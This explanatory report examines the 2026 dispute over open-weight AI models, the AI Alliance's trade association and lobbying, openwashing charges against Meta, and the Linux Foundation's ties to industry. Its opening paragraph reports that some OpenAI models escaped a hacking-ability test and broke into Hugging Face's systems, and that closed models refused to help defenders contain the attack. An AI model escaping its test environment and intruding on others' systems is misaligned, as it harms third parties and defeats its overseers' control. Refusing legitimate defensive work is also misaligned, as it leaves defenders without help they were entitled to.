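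In its post, the Foundation cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which some OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said that it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. The incident is good evidence that a closed laboratory can lose control of its models, and that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. But attackers would also value such a model, and one incident cannot show whether they or defenders would benefit more overall.

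The signatories also cited the history of open-source software, which has often become safer because many people inspect the code. Withers had written in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. Two differences seem to matter here. Nobody can yet read a model's weights to find a fault the way programmers can read source code. Also, users of a program generally want the repaired version, but someone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old copy.

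Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access and competition, but disagreed that openness reliably helps defenders. His main example was biology. He feared that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic therefore wanted safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The letter's security argument was about cyberattacks and did not mention biology.

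Neither side wanted a ban and both favoured testing, so they were closer than the dispute suggested. They differed over what should happen before anyone had been hurt. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and the Foundation asked policymakers to address "specific, demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for most software, because the maker can fix a fault once it is discovered, but it is much riskier for a model that might help to start a pandemic, because the weights would already be public by the time the harm was demonstrated.

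Marginal risk does not decide the question either. After Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, another open model of similar ability would add little danger, because anyone could already download K3. Assessing marginal risk is most useful for the first open model to gain a new dangerous ability, and it requires test results from before the release. The Foundation wrote that AI "still requires rigorous testing" but did not say whether governments should make developers do it.

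## The 2025 trade association and the charge of industry lobbying

On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance incorporated as two non-profits, one of which is a trade association that campaigns for open-source AI. Since the alliance's launch, critics had suspected it of serving its corporate members. Part of that charge is easy to settle from the association's own account of its work, but other parts concern Meta or the AI industry in general.

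### Two bodies and their boards

One of the two bodies is a research and education lab meant to support scientific and open-source projects. The alliance planned it as a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. The other is a "technology and advocacy association" and a 501(c)(6), the category for business associations. The AI Alliance (2025) gave it work on advocacy, policy, industry standards and technology development. The alliance now calls the lab the AI Alliance Community and the association the AI Alliance Association.

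The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page changed a good deal over the following 17 months:

| Date | Board of the lab | Board of the association |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (announcement) | Anthony Annunziata of IBM and an unnamed person from Meta as co-chairs; BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | Annunziata and an unnamed person from Meta as co-chairs; Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| 2 April 2026 | The same, with the Meta and ETH Zurich seats "to be announced" | The same, with the Meta seat "to be announced" |
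| 15 August 2026 | Annunziata as chairman; Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun | Annunziata only |
| 29 November 2026 | The same without Annunziata | Nobody listed |

The alliance did not announce a seat for the Linux Foundation on either board. It also had a steering committee for its projects, with representatives of 20 member organisations. The announcement did not name them, so the Foundation may have had a place there.

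Meta was a co-chair mostly in name, since the alliance named no Meta representative on any of these dates. LeCun had been Meta's chief AI scientist, but he had left to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs, by the time the alliance listed him.

No public explanation has turned up for why Meta and ServiceNow left the lists, or for Annunziata's departure between August and late November. IBM had not broken with the alliance. One of its researchers in Zurich still led the alliance's European work on 29 November, and the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page records an October meetup at an IBM office in New York. The blank under the association's name doesn't prove that it had no directors, because a non-profit corporation must normally have some.

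### What the dues pay for

While recruiting members for the association in July 2026, the AI Alliance wrote that dues "fund policy and advocacy" and that members cannot deduct the part spent on lobbying as a business expense. US tax law generally requires an association that lobbies to tell its members this or pay a tax itself, so the notice is routine, but it means the association expected to lobby. The association did not publish how much of the dues would go to lobbying or the price of membership.

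Influence over policy depends on the class of membership. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members get a vote for the committee. Large companies in the Silver class get neither. Non-profits can join only if they are "industry-aligned". They are in the same class as start-ups and small firms, which also get no seat or vote. The association doesn't list universities or public agencies in any membership class.

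The association planned four kinds of policy work for 2026 and 2027:

- A public campaign using press coverage, expert voices and open letters.
- Explanatory publications on the main topics in dispute.
- "Targeted education" for Congress, the administration and federal agencies.
- A policy framework for AI modelled on the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*.

The last item is modeled on a 1997 Clinton administration document, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. The comparison fits the association's pitch, since the AI Alliance's summary of a July 2026 webinar likened open-source AI to the internet in 1994 and closed models to the early walled-off online services.

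The association justified all this by telling prospective members that the "other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation "could significantly block open source AI models". It did not say who the other side was. It was still using these words on 29 July 2026, when Google and OpenAI had just signed the open letter against premature restrictions and Anthropic had denied ever advocating a ban. Some people did want stricter rules, but the largest makers of closed models were not asking for a ban on open weights.

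The alliance's founders were also well-funded. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That sum covers all of Meta's interests, from advertising to privacy, so it can't be counted as spending on open models. The consumer group Public Citizen found in *Generative Influence* that 3,570 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI at least once in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many worked for either side of the dispute over open weights.

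### Who gains from free models

Some critics wrote about the alliance itself. O'Brien (2023), reporting the launch for the Associated Press, grouped the alliance with efforts by technology leaders who called for regulation while "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favor". On the same day, Lazzaro asked in Fortune whether the alliance's work on the meaning of "open" might further benefit incumbents.

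The alliance's members have clear commercial motives for supporting open models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it few sales and puts pressure on rivals that charge for theirs. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business model. LeCun, while still at Meta, had predicted to The New York Times that the open platform would win, a remark quoted in Low's (2023) blog post about the launch. IBM sells software and consulting to businesses that run AI, whoever made the model, and the chip makers in the alliance gain if more customers run models on their own machines.

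The alliance's arguments could still be right, whatever its members' motives. A start-up that downloads a free model, for example, benefits regardless of why Meta released it. But those motives are a reason to check the arguments, including the economic figures in the alliance's comment on the AI Action Plan.

The usual reply is that the alliance was never just a group of companies. Lazzaro herself wrote that Meta's fellow founders, who included CERN, the Linux Foundation and many universities, gave the group "some sense of balance". Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) also named CERN, NASA and the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group. This description of the founders is accurate, and it would be unfair to call the whole alliance of 2023 a corporate front.

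The alliance's mix of companies, universities and public bodies is a much weaker defence of the association than of the alliance itself. Companies took all four seats on the association's first board, and its policy committee is open only to members that pay for the higher membership classes. The universities and public bodies have no evident say in what the association asks of Congress. They still add to its standing, because the association advertises the alliance's 200-plus members on its recruitment page.

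Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* attacked the two founders on other grounds. It argued that openness should extend to the environmental costs of AI and the treatment of the people who work on it. It cited a lawsuit by content moderators in Kenya over pay and conditions at Meta, and IBM's hiring freeze for thousands of office jobs it expected AI to take over. These complaints about Meta and IBM as employers are serious and undercut the founders' claim to moral superiority, but they are not evidence about the alliance's influence on regulation.

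### Meta's use of the word "open"

The charge of openwashing is mainly about Meta. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), set it out in *Meta's LLaMa 2 license is not Open Source* (2023), five months before the alliance launched. He welcomed Meta's decision to give more people access to a powerful model but objected to calling it open source. The OSI's definition of open source bars licences from discriminating against particular users or uses. Meta's licence did both by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission and forbidding a list of uses. The OSI repeated the objection in 2025, after Meta had released several newer versions of Llama.

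The OSI is right about the definition. The licence's restrictions keep it from being open source, even if Meta could defend them by arguing that they affect very few users and that some of the forbidden uses are crimes anyway. The label can also be worth money. The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from some paperwork, so a company has a reason to want the term defined loosely.

The AI Alliance shares some of the blame, because it had presented Llama as an example of an open model and told the US government that a formal definition of open-source AI was premature. Its fullest reply, *Defining Open Source AI*, warns against a single solution for everyone and points out that datasets, safety benchmarks and software tools matter as well as models. The alliance adds that it tries "to release as much as possible" in its own model projects.

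This is a reasonable case for looking beyond model weights, but it doesn't answer the OSI's objection, which was about licence restrictions and applies however many other materials a developer publishes. The commitment also covers only the alliance's own projects, so Meta and the other members can still use the word as they like.

### Openness and concentration

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader criticism of the AI industry, with Meta as one example, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). Their argument would apply even to a model with a perfect licence.

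Widder, Whittaker and West looked at what it takes to build and run a large AI system: models, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power. They saw real benefits in openness, which can let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system. But a free model does not come with the chips needed to run it for millions of users, or with the money and data to train its successor, and a few companies control most of those resources. They therefore concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that talk of openness often helps large companies increase it.

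They also argued that a company can profit from a free software framework because developers learn to build systems that fit the company's own. One of their examples was PyTorch, which Meta created and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2022. The move ended Meta's sole control of PyTorch, but Meta still benefits from a supply of engineers who already know its tools.

The alliance had told the US government that open models increase competition, and events since 2024 give that claim some support. Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought real competition among model makers, but it did not reduce the concentration in chips and data centres, and cheaper models may increase demand for both. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different markets, and the word "alone" is important in the Nature paper's conclusion.

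The alliance has one project meant to address the shortage of computing power and data. Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026, is a consortium whose members would share both to build models together. The alliance's fundraising targets include 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, or 10,000 AI chips running for a year. That could train a substantial model, but the leading developers run hundreds of thousands of chips.

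### How separate the lab is

Defenders can also say that the association does the lobbying and the research lab is not involved. The AI Alliance describes them as "two separate non-profit organizations", and legally they are. A company's dues to the association are not a donation to the lab, and a scientist can work on one of the lab's datasets without endorsing a policy paper.

In practice, the lab and the association overlap. Annunziata sat on both boards until at least August 2026, and the same staff run marketing and finance for both bodies. Companies that join the association automatically belong to the Community. The association raises money for Project Tapestry, although the AI Alliance made the lab the project's host, and the two bodies share a fundraising target of more than $100 million. On an undated page about itself, the AI Alliance calls the whole alliance a 501(c)(3) and lists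 advocacy on AI policy among its three main activities. Charities may do some policy advocacy, and many pair themselves with a body that can lobby more freely. But it is hard to treat the lab as independent of the association when they share so much.

In June 2025 the alliance called the lab a "registered" 501(c)(3). But on 30 November 2026 it was telling donors that the tax authorities had not yet approved the application for that status and that donations might not be deductible.

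The association's 501(c)(6) status does not support the charge of lobbying. The Linux Foundation is also a 501(c)(6), as is the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language. Other open-source foundations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, are charities. A 501(c)(6) may spend nearly all its effort hosting code, as the Linux Foundation does, or put policy first, as the alliance's association does in its list of priorities.

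### The Linux Foundation and Meta's study

There is no sign that the Linux Foundation paid dues to the association or sat on its policy committee. It is connected to the lobbying more loosely, in that its membership helped make the alliance look balanced in 2023 and it has not publicly objected to how the alliance used that membership.

A similar charge could be made against the Foundation directly, since companies supply most of its money and directors. In 2026 it defended open weights alongside both of the alliance's founders, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists them all as signatories. The Foundation's income does not obviously depend on that position, because some of its funders keep their best models closed. The charge is easier to make against its research on open-source AI.

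In May 2025 the Foundation's research arm published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a study by Anna Hermansen and Cailean Osborne, commissioned by Meta. It combines industry surveys with earlier academic work, and its conclusions are favourable to open-source AI. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 89% used open-source AI in some form. Two-thirds of organisations thought open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI, and nearly half gave cost as a reason for choosing open source.

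These findings are plausible, but they show less about economic effects than the title suggests. A company could meet the threshold of "in some form" while relying on closed models for most of its work. The cost figures reflect what organisations believe, and a free model still needs hardware and staff. The study also repeats an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. That estimate comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, and covers ordinary software, not AI models.

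Meta's role was public, and a sponsor's interest doesn't make survey results false. Still, Meta was giving away models and opposing restrictions on them, and it could now cite a study with the Linux Foundation's name on it.

Nagle, a business school professor, is also the Foundation's advising chief economist. At an event in a House of Representatives office building, he argued that restricting open-source development would put the US at a massive competitive disadvantage to China, according to the Georgetown Center for Business and Public Policy's *From the Hilltop to Capitol Hill*. Any member of Congress in the audience would have heard the case against restrictions from someone with a Linux Foundation title, although an adviser's remarks are not the Foundation's policy and there is no evidence that Meta was involved in them.
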